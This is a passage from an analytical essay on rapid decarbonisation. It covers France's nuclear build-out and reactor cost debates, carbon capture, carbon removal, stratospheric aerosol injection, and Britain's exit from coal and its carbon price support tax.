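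Very few people had to agree to the French nuclear plan. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) describes a network of a few hundred state engineers who had trained at the same elite schools and ran EDF, the atomic energy commission and much of the industry ministry. A committee drawn from this circle made the main choices, and governments endorsed them. Messmer did not put the plan to parliament. EDF borrowed much of the money abroad with the state's backing, and by the early 1980s its debt was almost twice its yearly turnover.

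EDF also kept the engineering simple by dropping France's own gas-cooled design and standardising on pressurised water reactors (PWRs), which French companies built under licence from the American firm Westinghouse. EDF managed the construction itself. Marcel Boiteux, who headed EDF, recalled that when an engineer proposed an improvement, managers said "right now, we change nothing" and filed it for the next series.

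| Series | Reactors | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|
| 900 MW (three similar series) | 34 | 63–67 months |
| 1,300 MW, Westinghouse design | 8 | 78 months |
| 1,300 MW, modified French version | 12 | 90 months |
| 1,500 MW, new French design (N4) | 4 | 126 months |

The plan survived a change of government. François Mitterrand campaigned for president in 1981 promising to pause new reactor orders and hold a referendum. After he won, parliament debated nuclear power for two days, and the government cut the next batch of orders from nine reactors to six.

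### How fast emissions fell

Before the new reactors opened, French electricity emitted 400 to 500 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. RTE's figures show this falling by a factor of four during the 1980s, to less than 100 grams. The average yearly decline was

1 − (1/4)^(1/10) ≈ 13%

French electricity improved at twice the rate required in the first section's rough example, where CO2 per unit of energy had to fall by about 6.6% a year to follow UNEP's path. *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (2022) calculates that the world could get close to zero emissions by cutting them 15% a year for 28 years. That would leave about 1% of today's emissions, and the French rate over the same period would leave about 2%.

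These comparisons overstate France's progress in two ways. The 13% figure leaves out the years before the first reactors came online. Counted from Messmer's announcement, the decline to 1990 averages about 9% a year. The 13% figure also covers only electricity. Cars, boilers and factories kept burning oil and gas, and France's total CO2 emissions from fossil fuels fell by only about a fifth in the 1980s, or 2% a year. Imported fossil fuels still meet almost 60% of the country's energy needs.

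The effect has lasted, though. In 2000, French electricity emitted 80 grams per kilowatt-hour, while German and British electricity emitted well over 500, according to Our World in Data (2025). France then closed most of its coal and oil plants and added wind and solar power, and its emissions fell to 19.6 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2025. That is just inside the range of 10–20 grams that Climate Analytics' *What is France's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?* gives as compatible with the 1.5°C limit in 2030.

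Few countries have replaced fossil fuels as quickly as France did. *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline* (Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) compares 43 past declines in fossil-fuelled electricity with scenarios that meet the 1.5°C target. In half of the scenarios, coal power in Asia declines faster than it did in any of the precedents. Many of the other declines in the scenarios have precedents only where a country replaced oil because its energy supply was under threat. *Can history teach us how to reduce fossil reliance?*, from Chalmers University of Technology, adds that rapid declines in larger countries required a competing technology and capable institutions as well as a strong motive, so neither political will nor technology was enough on its own.

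France also built so many reactors partly because it overestimated demand. In 1973 the planning committee expected the country to use 750 TWh of electricity in 2000, but actual use was 430 TWh. EDF ended up with far more reactors than France needed, so it exported about a fifth of its nuclear output and promoted electric heating to use up more. A government with better forecasts would have built less and cut emissions more slowly.

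### Did experience make French reactors more expensive?

EDF kept its construction costs secret for decades, so Grubler had to infer them. He divided the company's total construction spending each year among the reactors then being built, using an assumed pattern of how spending on a typical reactor rises and falls as work proceeds. On his best estimate, the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 4,200 francs in 1974 to 14,500 for the last reactors, at 1998 prices. He called this "negative learning" because costs rose with experience, even under the most favourable institutions any Western country had.

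In 2012 the French national auditor published actual construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found that these costs rose by 3.8% a year on average, compared with 9% on Grubler's estimates. His estimates had been about right for the early reactors and too high for the late ones. But the auditor had left out about €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, as Grubler and two colleagues later pointed out. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, obtained the missing engineering costs from EDF. On their figures, the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.4 between a pair of reactors finished in 1980 and another pair finished in 2000.

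Interest explains some of the remaining difference. Grubler's totals include it, while the later studies use "overnight" costs, which is what a reactor would cost if a company could build it in one night. If a company borrows evenly over T years at an interest rate r, then

total cost = overnight cost × (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

At a 7% rate, interest adds 20% to the cost of a reactor that takes five years to build and 45% to the cost of one that takes ten. The last French reactors took nearly twice as long to build as the first, so including interest at this rate increases the 2.4-fold rise in cost to about 2.9-fold.

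These researchers all agree that costs rose from one series to the next, but they disagree about why. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used French and American data to separate several kinds of experience, and found that a builder's costs fell only when it repeated a model it had built before. They put the saving on a second unit at 12.4%, but their formula, in which 1% more experience lowers the cost by 0.124%, implies a saving of about 8% when experience doubles. Both figures are well below the 20% learning rate for solar panels, and a builder loses most of the saving when it changes the design.

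Grubler thinks that complexity grows with experience in a technology this large, whatever the institutions. But his own history gives some support to the view that institutions matter. EDF wanted bigger reactors because it expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the atomic energy commission wanted its own design. None of these choices was physically necessary. France might have kept costs nearly flat by repeating its 900 MW model, but by the 1980s it had too much capacity to justify another long series.

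### The quarrel over South Korea

The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a 2016 article by Jessica Lovering and two co-authors that covered 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. The article found that the steep rise in American costs was unusual and that South Korea's costs had fallen continuously. The institute, which favours nuclear power, concluded that rising costs are not inherent to the technology.

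Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected nearly all of that paper's argument. They objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of delays, and that the early American reactors in the data were too small to be much of a guide to modern ones. In the modern era only South Korea's costs had clearly fallen, and those figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that the critics were confusing trends in actual costs with overruns against estimates.

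Overnight cost is a reasonable measure of whether reactors themselves got more expensive to build, though the critics are right that a buyer also has to pay the interest. Some evidence on South Korea doesn't depend on the utility's accounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency records when construction starts and when a reactor joins the grid, and Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel calculate from these dates that South Korean reactors took 4.9 years on average, compared with 9.3 in the United States. Long construction usually means high costs, so South Korea's reactors were probably cheaper than American ones, even if the exact cost figures are doubtful. Like France, South Korea had a single utility that managed its own construction.

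### Why American construction stalled

American utilities ordered roughly 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half of them. The reactors they finished became much more expensive over time. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's data, inflation-adjusted costs range from about €600 per kilowatt for a reactor completed in 1972 to €8,500 for one completed in 1989.

Slowing growth in demand was an early problem for American utilities. Before 1973 electricity use grew by about 7% a year, which doubles it in a decade. Afterwards it grew by 2 or 3%, so a utility that had planned for twice the demand needed only about a quarter more. EDF had also overestimated demand, but it abandoned none of its orders, according to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power. American utilities answered to shareholders and state regulators, who did not want to pay for unneeded plants. Interest rates then rose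 sharply, and at 12%, interest on a ten-year project nearly doubles its cost.

Regulation made projects take longer. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to properly examine the environmental effects of reactors. The ruling affected 88 reactor projects already under way, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators demanded more changes, often to half-built plants. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's model implies that the accident lengthened American construction times by about 30% but had no significant effect in France, which was building much the same kind of reactor.

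*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Changing safety rules were one cause, and crews having to redo work was another. But regulation can't be the whole explanation. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found costs rising by 15–20% in a single year as early as 1967–68, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

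Local opponents in the United States could also stop a reactor, unlike those in France. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, but the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed without selling power commercially.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the four standard reactor designs that American utilities built most and found that costs rose within every one. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. These results complicate another common explanation for rising costs, which is that dozens of utilities hired different builders and customised their plants. However, plants that shared a reactor model often had different builders, buildings and sites, so they were only partly standardised. That fits the finding that builders learn only by repeating their own work.

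### Vogtle, Flamanville and the Chinese reactors

Both countries have tried to build reactors again this century, with poor results. At Vogtle in Georgia, two Westinghouse reactors were originally priced at $14 billion but cost about $35 billion. They started in 2023 and 2024, seven years late. A South Carolina utility abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending $9 billion. In France, EDF began Flamanville 3 in 2007, expecting to finish in five years for €3.3 billion. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024. Institut Avant-garde's *Relancer le nucléaire* (2025) puts the total cost at €23 billion in 2023 prices.

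China built the same designs. Its first reactor of the Flamanville type took nine years, compared with seventeen at Flamanville. Its first of the Vogtle type also took about nine, only slightly less than in Georgia, so new designs are slow to build even in China. But China kept building. It has approved around ten reactors a year since 2022, and reactors of its own Hualong One design typically take five or six years. Its nuclear output grew from almost nothing in the early 1990s to 488 TWh in 2025, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Its costs appear to be far lower than Western ones, though outsiders can't check them well. Nuclear power still supplies only about 5% of China's electricity.

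The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) argues that Western governments could bring costs down by committing to more reactors, so that builders can use what they have just relearned. The French and Chinese records support this. But the government has to commit while the last project's overruns are still in the news, and a saving of about 8% per doubling would take a long time to make up for the overruns at Flamanville.

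### Could a democracy do it again?

French leaders showed political will when they chose a policy they thought would work, let EDF take on huge debts for it and kept it after an election. They needed a reactor that already worked and looked cheap next to oil, which had quadrupled in price, but they didn't need reactors to keep getting cheaper. Grubler estimates that the whole programme produced electricity for about €31 per megawatt-hour at 2008 prices, so it required little sacrifice. France therefore shows that a government can move fast with an affordable technology whose costs are rising, but not that one would do so with an expensive technology for the sake of the climate.

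France was a democracy at the time, but an unusually closed one. Citizens could not see what the reactors cost until 2000, and no independent safety regulator existed until 2006. Secrecy may not have been essential to building quickly, since Sweden started up twelve reactors between 1972 and 1985, about as much capacity per person as France, and held a referendum on nuclear power during that period. Still, Grubler doubted that even France could repeat its programme, and events so far support him. President Macron announced six new reactors in February 2022, and by 2025 EDF was aiming to start the first in 2038. The first reactor would thus take sixteen years from announcement to start-up, while EDF's *L'énergie des Français depuis 80 ans* counts 56 built in the fifteen years after 1974.

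Germany was just as determined to close reactors. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens legislated a phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's government postponed it in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan the next year, and parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every plant. The last three shut in April 2023, when coal still supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity. German reactors had produced about 140 TWh in 2010. Using that much nuclear power to replace coal would have avoided up to 130 million tonnes of CO2 a year, around a fifth of the country's present emissions.

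Those plants were already built and cheap to run, so neither technology nor cost explains the decision. Most German politicians considered accidents and nuclear waste the more serious danger. But the anti-nuclear movement also helped pass the feed-in tariff, and it's hard to say whether Germany would have paid for so many early solar panels if its voters had been content with their reactors.

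## Carbon capture, carbon removal and sunlight reflection

France could burn less oil because nuclear reactors replaced it. Three other technologies would limit the harm from continued fossil fuel use. Carbon capture stops CO2 from leaving a chimney, carbon removal takes it back out of the air, and sunlight reflection cools the planet without reducing CO2. A technological fix is supposed to spare governments a political fight, so it matters how much political effort each of these would still need.

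### Capture at power stations and factories

Most capture plants pass exhaust gas through a liquid that binds CO2. Operators heat the liquid to release the CO2, compress it and pump it into porous rock deep underground. In a coal power station, this uses around a fifth or more of the energy, so the station burns more fuel for the same output. The cost depends mainly on how concentrated the CO2 is. In *Is carbon capture too expensive?* (2021), Adam Baylin-Stern and Niels Berghout of the IEA put the cost at $15–25 a tonne for ethanol plants, whose waste gas is nearly pure CO2, and $40–120 for cement works and power stations.

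Oil companies have injected captured CO2 into old fields since the early 1970s to push out more oil, and this is still its main use. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Does the world need ‘carbon capture and storage’ to reach net-zero?*, counts 75 projects that capture 62.5 million tonnes a year, less than 0.2% of the world's fossil emissions. Nearly four fifths of that CO2 comes from processing fossil fuels, and almost three quarters is used to produce more oil. The Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) lists 113 projects able to capture 68 million tonnes, though plants capture less than their capacity. According to Imperial College London's *First complete record of global underground CO₂ storage gives hope during COP30* (2025), companies stored 383 million tonnes between 1996 and 2024, about four days of today's fossil emissions.

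Bacilieri, Black and Way (2023), in *Assessing the relative costs of high-CCS and low-CCS pathways*, found that carbon capture has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. They looked separately at capture, transport and storage, and found that costs had not fallen with experience in any of them. The climate scientist Myles Allen (2023), in *Note on “Assessing the relative costs of high-CCS and low-CCS pathways”*, accepted the finding but wrote that it should make people ask why past policies failed to bring costs down. That question is reasonable, because only seven coal power stations in the world capture their CO2, so builders have had few chances to repeat a design. Oil companies that buy CO2 from gas processing also have little reason to improve capture at a cement works. Fifty years of oil recovery did not make capture cheap, but we can't tell from that record whether building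 a long series of identical plants would.

Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024) found in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* that 88% of the carbon capture capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 was never built. For power stations the figure was over 90%. They estimated that capacity would reach between 70 and 370 million tonnes of CO2 a year by 2030. The upper figure requires planned capacity to double by 2025 and the failure rate to fall by about half, to the 45% seen in early American nuclear projects. Global CCS Institute figures now put the combined capacity of existing plants and those under construction at 124 million tonnes a year, which suggests that the 2030 total will be in the lower part of that range.

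Government support largely determines which projects go ahead. The IEA's *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026) reports that the American tax credit of $85 a tonne has kept cheap capture projects going at ethanol and fertiliser plants, while costlier power and industrial projects have stalled. The politics is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the technology. But in Europe, where governments have offered long contracts that guarantee a capture project's revenue, even cement makers have committed to building. Britain accounts for about 85% of the $15 billion that commercial lenders have put into carbon capture over two years. Its government has promised up to £21.7 billion over 25 years, three quarters of it from levies on consumers.

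Norway began taxing CO2 from offshore oil and gas production in 1991. The state oil company had to remove CO2 from its Sleipner field's gas before selling the gas, and from 1996 it pumped that CO2 under the seabed to avoid the tax. Companies elsewhere could have done the same, but most released their CO2 into the air because it cost nothing.

Working plants often capture less than planned. British guidelines specify 95%, but the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank critical of the technology, found rates from 17% at a steelworks to 80% at the best hydrogen plants. Capture also doesn't stop methane from leaking before the gas reaches the power station. Gabbatiss cites an estimate that a planned gas plant in Teesside could cut emissions by three quarters compared with an ordinary one, or by only a quarter if it burns imported gas with high leakage.

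Cement is the best case for carbon capture. It causes about 7% of global emissions, and much of its CO2 comes from the limestone itself, so clean electricity would not eliminate those emissions. Power stations are a weaker case now that wind and solar power are cheap. Between 2021 and 2025, the IEA cut the fossil power capacity with carbon capture in its net-zero scenario for 2050 from about 400 GW to 240 GW. Yet heavy industry makes up less than a tenth of announced capture capacity. Bacilieri and colleagues want governments to build much more carbon capture, but only for uses like cement that have few alternatives.

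### Taking CO2 back out of the air

Forests account for nearly all the carbon removal attributable to human activity, about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi et al., 2026) estimates that all the newer methods together removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, about a thousandth as much. *Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum et al., 2026) compiles cost estimates, some for existing facilities and some for future ones.

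| Method | How it works | Removed in 2025, tonnes | Estimated cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochar | Producers heat plant waste with little oxygen, and farmers dig the charcoal into soil | 1,460,000 | $70–360 |
| Bioenergy with capture | Plants absorb CO2, and a fuel plant or power station using them captures it | 510,000 | $15–400 |
| Enhanced weathering | Farmers spread crushed rock that reacts with CO2 | 3,800 | $50 to over $300 |
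| Direct air capture | Fans blow air through a filter or liquid that binds CO2 | 1,500 | $400–2,500 |

The Global Carbon Project calculates that newer carbon removal methods offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions. Direct air capture alone offset a little over one second of emissions.

Air contains about 428 parts per million of CO2, roughly one 300th of the concentration in a coal plant's exhaust. A cubic metre holds about 0.8 grams, so even a perfect filter would have to process 1.3 million cubic metres of air to collect a tonne. *Path to full climate protection must involve science and tech*, an opinion article in China Daily, puts the energy needed at 2,000 kilowatt-hours or more per tonne. A coal power station emits about two tonnes of CO2 to generate that much electricity, so a machine running on coal power would add more CO2 to the air than it removed.

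The largest plant now operating is Mammoth in Iceland, which the Swiss company Climeworks designed to capture 36,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. *Kosten der CO2-Entnahme* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that it removed 675 tonnes in the first half of 2026, after subtracting its own emissions. That was almost six times as much as a year earlier but less than 4% of the design rate. Climeworks' cost is close to $1,000 a tonne, and the company aims for $400–500 by the end of the decade. Occidental Petroleum's Stratos plant in Texas would be far larger, at 500,000 tonnes a year. It was due to open in late 2024, but *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company now says it will start at the end of 2026.

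Fuss and colleagues cite a review which concluded that direct air capture could cost $100–600 a tonne once companies remove around a billion tonnes a year. The outcome depends heavily on the learning rate. Under Wright's law, a fall from $1,000 to $100 requires cumulative removal to grow by a factor of

(1,000/100)^(1/b)

Companies have removed roughly 3,000 tonnes so far. At solar power's 20% learning rate, that total would have to grow about 1,300-fold, to 4 million tonnes, for the cost to fall to $100 a tonne. At a 10% rate, it would have to grow about 3.8 million-fold, to 11 billion tonnes. If costs stay flat, as they have for capture at plants, they will never reach $100. Even the 20% rate seems too optimistic, because one full year of Stratos's operation would multiply the total by more than 150 and should then cut the cost by four fifths, which hardly anyone expects.

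### Why removal has so few buyers

CleanTechnica's *Why Direct Air Capture Won't Replicate the Solar Revolution* (2025) contrasts direct air capture with solar panels and batteries, which spread because they benefited millions of users directly. Someone who buys a solar panel gets electricity, while someone who pays to remove a tonne of CO2 gets a certificate and a tiny share of the benefit of a slightly cooler climate.

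Suppose a tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage worldwide and a country suffers a tenth of it. Removing the tonne is worth $20 to that country. Removal would cost the country more than it gains at $1,000 a tonne and even at $100, although at $100 the world as a whole would gain. Solar subsidies could eventually end because solar power became cheaper than coal power. The alternative to removal is doing nothing, which is free, so a lower cost reduces the subsidy that removal needs but doesn't eliminate it. Removal therefore depends more on political will than solar power does today.

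A few companies buy removal voluntarily, but the market is very narrow. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) finds that Microsoft bought 82% of the credits from newer methods, and the company has recently changed the pace of its purchases. Jendrischik reports that BloombergNEF expects the average carbon credit to cost only $29 in 2040. Even in a market restricted to real removal, BloombergNEF expects the price to peak at $174, less than half of Climeworks' target. Occidental's chief executive told investors in August that the company could not keep investing in low-carbon projects without support from regulators or other companies.

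Governments are beginning to create demand for carbon removal. Japan admitted removal credits to its emissions trading scheme in March 2026, Britain plans to do so from 2029, and the EU wants to buy 250 million tonnes, according to Jendrischik. Sulphur scrubbers, which clean the exhaust of coal power stations, are an encouraging precedent. They earn their owners little or nothing, yet West German power companies fitted them across most of their coal fleet within about five years of a 1983 regulation. Kazlou and colleagues use the spread of scrubbers as their most optimistic comparison for carbon capture. But scrubbers are easier to require than removal that mostly benefits other countries, because they clean the air of the voters who pay for them.

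### The removal that 1.5°C now requires

Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* explains that the world is about to pass 1.5°C, so it can meet that goal only "from above". Emissions must first fall to net zero to stop the warming, and removal must then exceed the remaining emissions to bring temperatures down. Edwards and colleagues find that emissions cuts account for at least 80% of the mitigation needed to reach net zero in cost-effective scenarios. But in the most ambitious scenarios, removal of all kinds rises to about 8.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050, four times today's amount. National pledges for 2050 fall 5.2 billion tonnes short of that.

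The newer carbon removal methods would have to grow from 2 million tonnes in 2025 to 70 million in 2030 and about 3.5 billion in 2050. At their recent growth rate of 36% a year, they would reach only 9.5 million by 2030, although the same rate sustained for 25 years would exceed the 2050 level. Solar power has grown faster than that for thirty years, but after the early subsidies it had customers who wanted the electricity. Projects using these newer removal methods have so far delivered only about a fifth of the increase their developers projected.

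UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Spread over 75 years, that is 4.3 billion tonnes a year. Removing that much each year by direct air capture, at $100–600 a tonne, would cost $430 billion to $2.6 trillion and use three times as much energy as all the world's solar panels generated in 2025. Forests and biochar would lower the cost, but forests can burn, and bioenergy crops compete with food. In *Getting real about capturing carbon from the air*, Herzog, Morris and colleagues argue that many 1.5°C scenarios assume direct air capture will be much cheaper and faster to build than is realistic.

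### Reflecting sunlight

In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into tiny droplets that reflected sunlight, and the Earth cooled by around half a degree for a year or so. Stratospheric aerosol injection would copy this effect using aircraft flying at an altitude of about 20 kilometres. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

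The direct cost of reflecting sunlight is low. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment* (2018) that a gradually growing programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year, after an initial $3.5 billion to develop a suitable aircraft. In a 2020 paper, Smith put the cost through 2100 at about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. Going by UNEP's ratio, cooling the planet by one degree through carbon removal would mean removing roughly 2,000 billion tonnes of CO2, which would cost $200 trillion at $100 a tonne.

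These figures cover only the flying and the sulphur, and the cooling lasts only while the flights continue. Robinson and Serin, of the London School of Economics, warn that temperatures could rise again immediately if the flights ended. They also warn that the oceans would keep acidifying and that altered monsoons could threaten food supplies in poorer countries. If aerosols were offsetting a degree of warming, most of it would return within a decade or two of the flights ending, several times faster than the present rate of warming. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that such a rebound is less likely than people fear, because several countries could keep spare aircraft and would have months to resume the flights. This safeguard depends on at least one capable government wanting to resume. Unless companies also remove the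 CO2, the flights might have to continue for centuries.

The politics of aerosols is almost the reverse of the free-riding problem. Emissions cuts are too expensive for one country to make for everybody's benefit, but one large country could easily afford aerosols and impose the results on everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem, in which the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for the rest. Jim Haywood and colleagues found in a 2013 modelling study that aerosols concentrated in the northern hemisphere could cause drought in the Sahel. Aerosols are the cheapest of the three technologies but would need the most difficult agreement, because governments would have to settle on a temperature and keep paying for it through wars and elections, and countries with a failed harvest would want to know whether the aerosols had caused it.

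### Experiments, start-ups and bans

Even small experiments have met strong opposition. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 to test their equipment, but cancelled it after the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected. They ended the project in 2024. But in 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling methods, including some small outdoor experiments.

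Private companies have been less patient. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sold "cooling credits". Mexico's government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban on such experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, which it hopes governments will buy. Tennessee banned sunlight reflection in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Many supporters of those laws believed a conspiracy theory that aircraft already secretly spray the public, so the bans are weak evidence of how voters judge the actual proposals.

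In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement on sunlight reflection. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or deploy it. More than 500 academics have signed a letter in support, and African environment ministers called for non-use in 2023. Supporters argue that no existing institution could control the technology fairly. More than 60 scientists, including the climate researcher James Hansen, signed an opposing letter in 2023, arguing that governments need research before they can judge the risks. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, countries could not agree to set up an expert group on it.

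### Does the promise of a fix weaken mitigation?

Critics of all three technologies fear that people will cut emissions less if they expect a fix later. Economists call this moral hazard, by analogy with an insured driver who takes more risks. Robinson and Serin warn against delaying available solutions in the hope of a later fix.

Experiments on the general public give mixed results. Christine Merk and colleagues told some of their more than 650 German participants about aerosol injection, then let everyone spend money on offsetting emissions. Those who had heard about aerosols did not pay less and, if anything, paid more (*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, 2016). One explanation is that the idea frightened them. But Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that Americans who read about carbon removal felt less threatened by climate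 change, which made them somewhat less supportive of emissions cuts. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that describing geoengineering as a major solution reduced support for cuts more than describing it as a partial one.

Talbot Andrews and colleagues tested policymakers' expectations in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). One player decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to preventing a simulated disaster. The others kept contributing when geoengineering was in use. But the deciding players often avoided geoengineering because they expected the others to stop contributing, even though using it would have left everyone better off.

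I find these experiments reassuring about ordinary people, but governments set emissions targets, often with the help of models that let later removal substitute for emissions cuts now. A model that assumes 320 billion tonnes of removal later this century can allow about seven more years of emissions at today's rate for the same temperature in 2100. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters objected to this in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), calling reliance on removal a high-stakes gamble. In 2020, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced a series of technological promises, from carbon capture to removal, and argued that each had helped make delay look compatible with climate targets.

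Saudi Arabia's insistence in Antalya on carbon capture fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Lina Lefstad, an economist at Lund University, doubts that the fossil fuel industry gains so much from the technology, because if it did, "we would have large-scale CCS by now". But a company that wants to delay regulation may need only the prospect of carbon capture, and a 2021 study that Gabbatiss cites found that fossil fuel companies had invested relatively little in the technology.

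If carbon removal were certain to arrive at a known price, a government could sensibly postpone its most expensive emissions cuts. But suppose it puts off 100 million tonnes of cuts because companies have announced plans to capture the same amount. At the failure rate Kazlou and colleagues found, the companies would capture 12 million tonnes, and the other 88 million would go into the air.

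## Britain's exit from coal, and the evidence on which policies cut emissions

British ministers once expected carbon capture to keep coal power going. In 2009 the climate secretary, Ed Miliband, announced that companies could build new coal power stations only if they fitted capture equipment, but no company built one. Britain's last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in the English Midlands, shut down on 30 September 2024 after 57 years. Coal had supplied about 96% of British electricity in the 1950s, according to OPB's *In a global climate milestone, the UK* (2024), and still 39% in 2012.

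Labour, coalition and Conservative governments all contributed to Britain's exit from coal, using pollution limits, a tax, subsidies and a deadline. Several of these measures took effect within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

### Old coal plants and spare gas plants

Britain had some advantages that owed little to climate policy. In the 1990s, newly privatised electricity companies built gas power stations because gas had become cheaper than coal. Coal's share of electricity fell from 65% to 32% in ten years, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*. Mining jobs had also fallen, from more than 700,000 in the 1950s to fewer than 50,000 by 1990, so few workers were left to defend coal.

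Britain's coal plants were also old, and no new unit had opened since 1986. E.On planned one at Kingsnorth in Kent, where climate protesters climbed the existing plant's chimney in 2007, but cancelled it in 2010. A 2013 law then limited new power stations to 450 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, about half of what an ordinary coal plant emits. Companies in Germany and the United States opened many new coal plants around 2010, so they had more to lose from closing them early.

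EU air-pollution rules put a time limit on many of the old plants. From 2008 large power stations had to meet stricter limits on sulphur dioxide and other local pollutants. Owners could avoid paying for new equipment if they ran a plant for no more than 20,000 hours over the next eight years, a little over a quarter of the time, and closed it by the end of 2015. They had to choose by 2004, four years before Britain had a climate law.

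### How a carbon price changes which plants run

Power companies can't store much electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. The cheapest plants run first, and more expensive ones start up as demand rises. Economists call this ranking the merit order. A carbon price changes it because coal plants emit more than gas plants:

running cost = fuel cost + carbon price × CO2 emitted per megawatt-hour

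British coal plants emitted about 0.89 tonnes of CO2 per MWh and gas plants about 0.40. Since 2005 both had needed permits from the EU's carbon market, but after the financial crisis there were too many permits and the price fell to around £5 a tonne. In April 2013 Britain added its own tax, the Carbon Price Support. The rate was about £5 a tonne in the first year, £10 in the second and £18 from April 2015.

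Suppose fuel costs £24 per MWh for a coal plant and £34 for a gas plant. (These two figures are invented.)

| Total carbon price per tonne | Coal plant's cost per MWh | Gas plant's cost per MWh | Runs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5, EU permits only | £28.45 | £36.00 | Coal |
| £10, with the 2013 tax | £32.90 | £38.00 | Coal |
| £23, with the 2015 tax | £44.47 | £43.20 | Gas |

Suppose coal power costs £24 per MWh and emits 0.89 tonnes of CO2, while gas power costs £34 and emits 0.40 tonnes. Gas becomes cheaper than coal when the carbon price passes (34 − 24) ÷ (0.89 − 0.40), or about £20 per tonne. A price of £10 therefore raises everyone's costs but hardly affects emissions, while £23 can cut them a great deal. If the country needs 20 GW from coal or gas, an hour of coal power emits 17,800 tonnes of CO2 and an hour of gas power emits 8,000, which is 55% less. The switch requires no new plants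 if 20 GW of gas capacity is standing idle. With only 5 GW of spare gas capacity, the same tax would cut emissions by just 14%.

Electricity buyers pay for this change because the most expensive plant in use normally sets the market price, which in this example rises from about £28 to £43. The government had planned for the tax and the EU permit together to cost £30 a tonne by 2020. After businesses complained about energy costs, it decided in 2014 to freeze the tax at £18.

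### How much the tax achieved

Leroutier (2022), in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, estimated that the tax cut emissions from British power stations by 20 to 26% a year on average between 2013 and 2017. Nearly every power station in Great Britain paid the tax, so Leroutier had no untaxed group at home for comparison and instead built a "synthetic UK", a weighted average of other EU countries. A computer program chose the weights so that the average resembled Britain before the tax in power emissions per person, coal and gas prices, need for fossil-fuelled power, and emissions from plants that were due to close. The synthetic UK was about half Ireland and a quarter Slovakia, with smaller shares of the Netherlands, Finland and the Czech Republic.

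These countries all belonged to the EU carbon market and followed the same air-pollution rules, but none had the British tax. By 2017 Britain's power emissions were half those of the synthetic UK. Over five years the difference came to 191 million tonnes of CO2. Leroutier then subtracted about 27 million tonnes for coal units that had switched to burning wood with a subsidy, 4 million for other new British policies and 18 million for emissions that the tax may have shifted to neighbouring countries. That left 143 million tonnes.

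As a check, Leroutier repeated the analysis for 13 countries without such a tax. None departed as sharply from its synthetic version after 2013. Britain would rank first of the 14 by chance about 7% of the time, which is the strongest result the test could give with so few countries.

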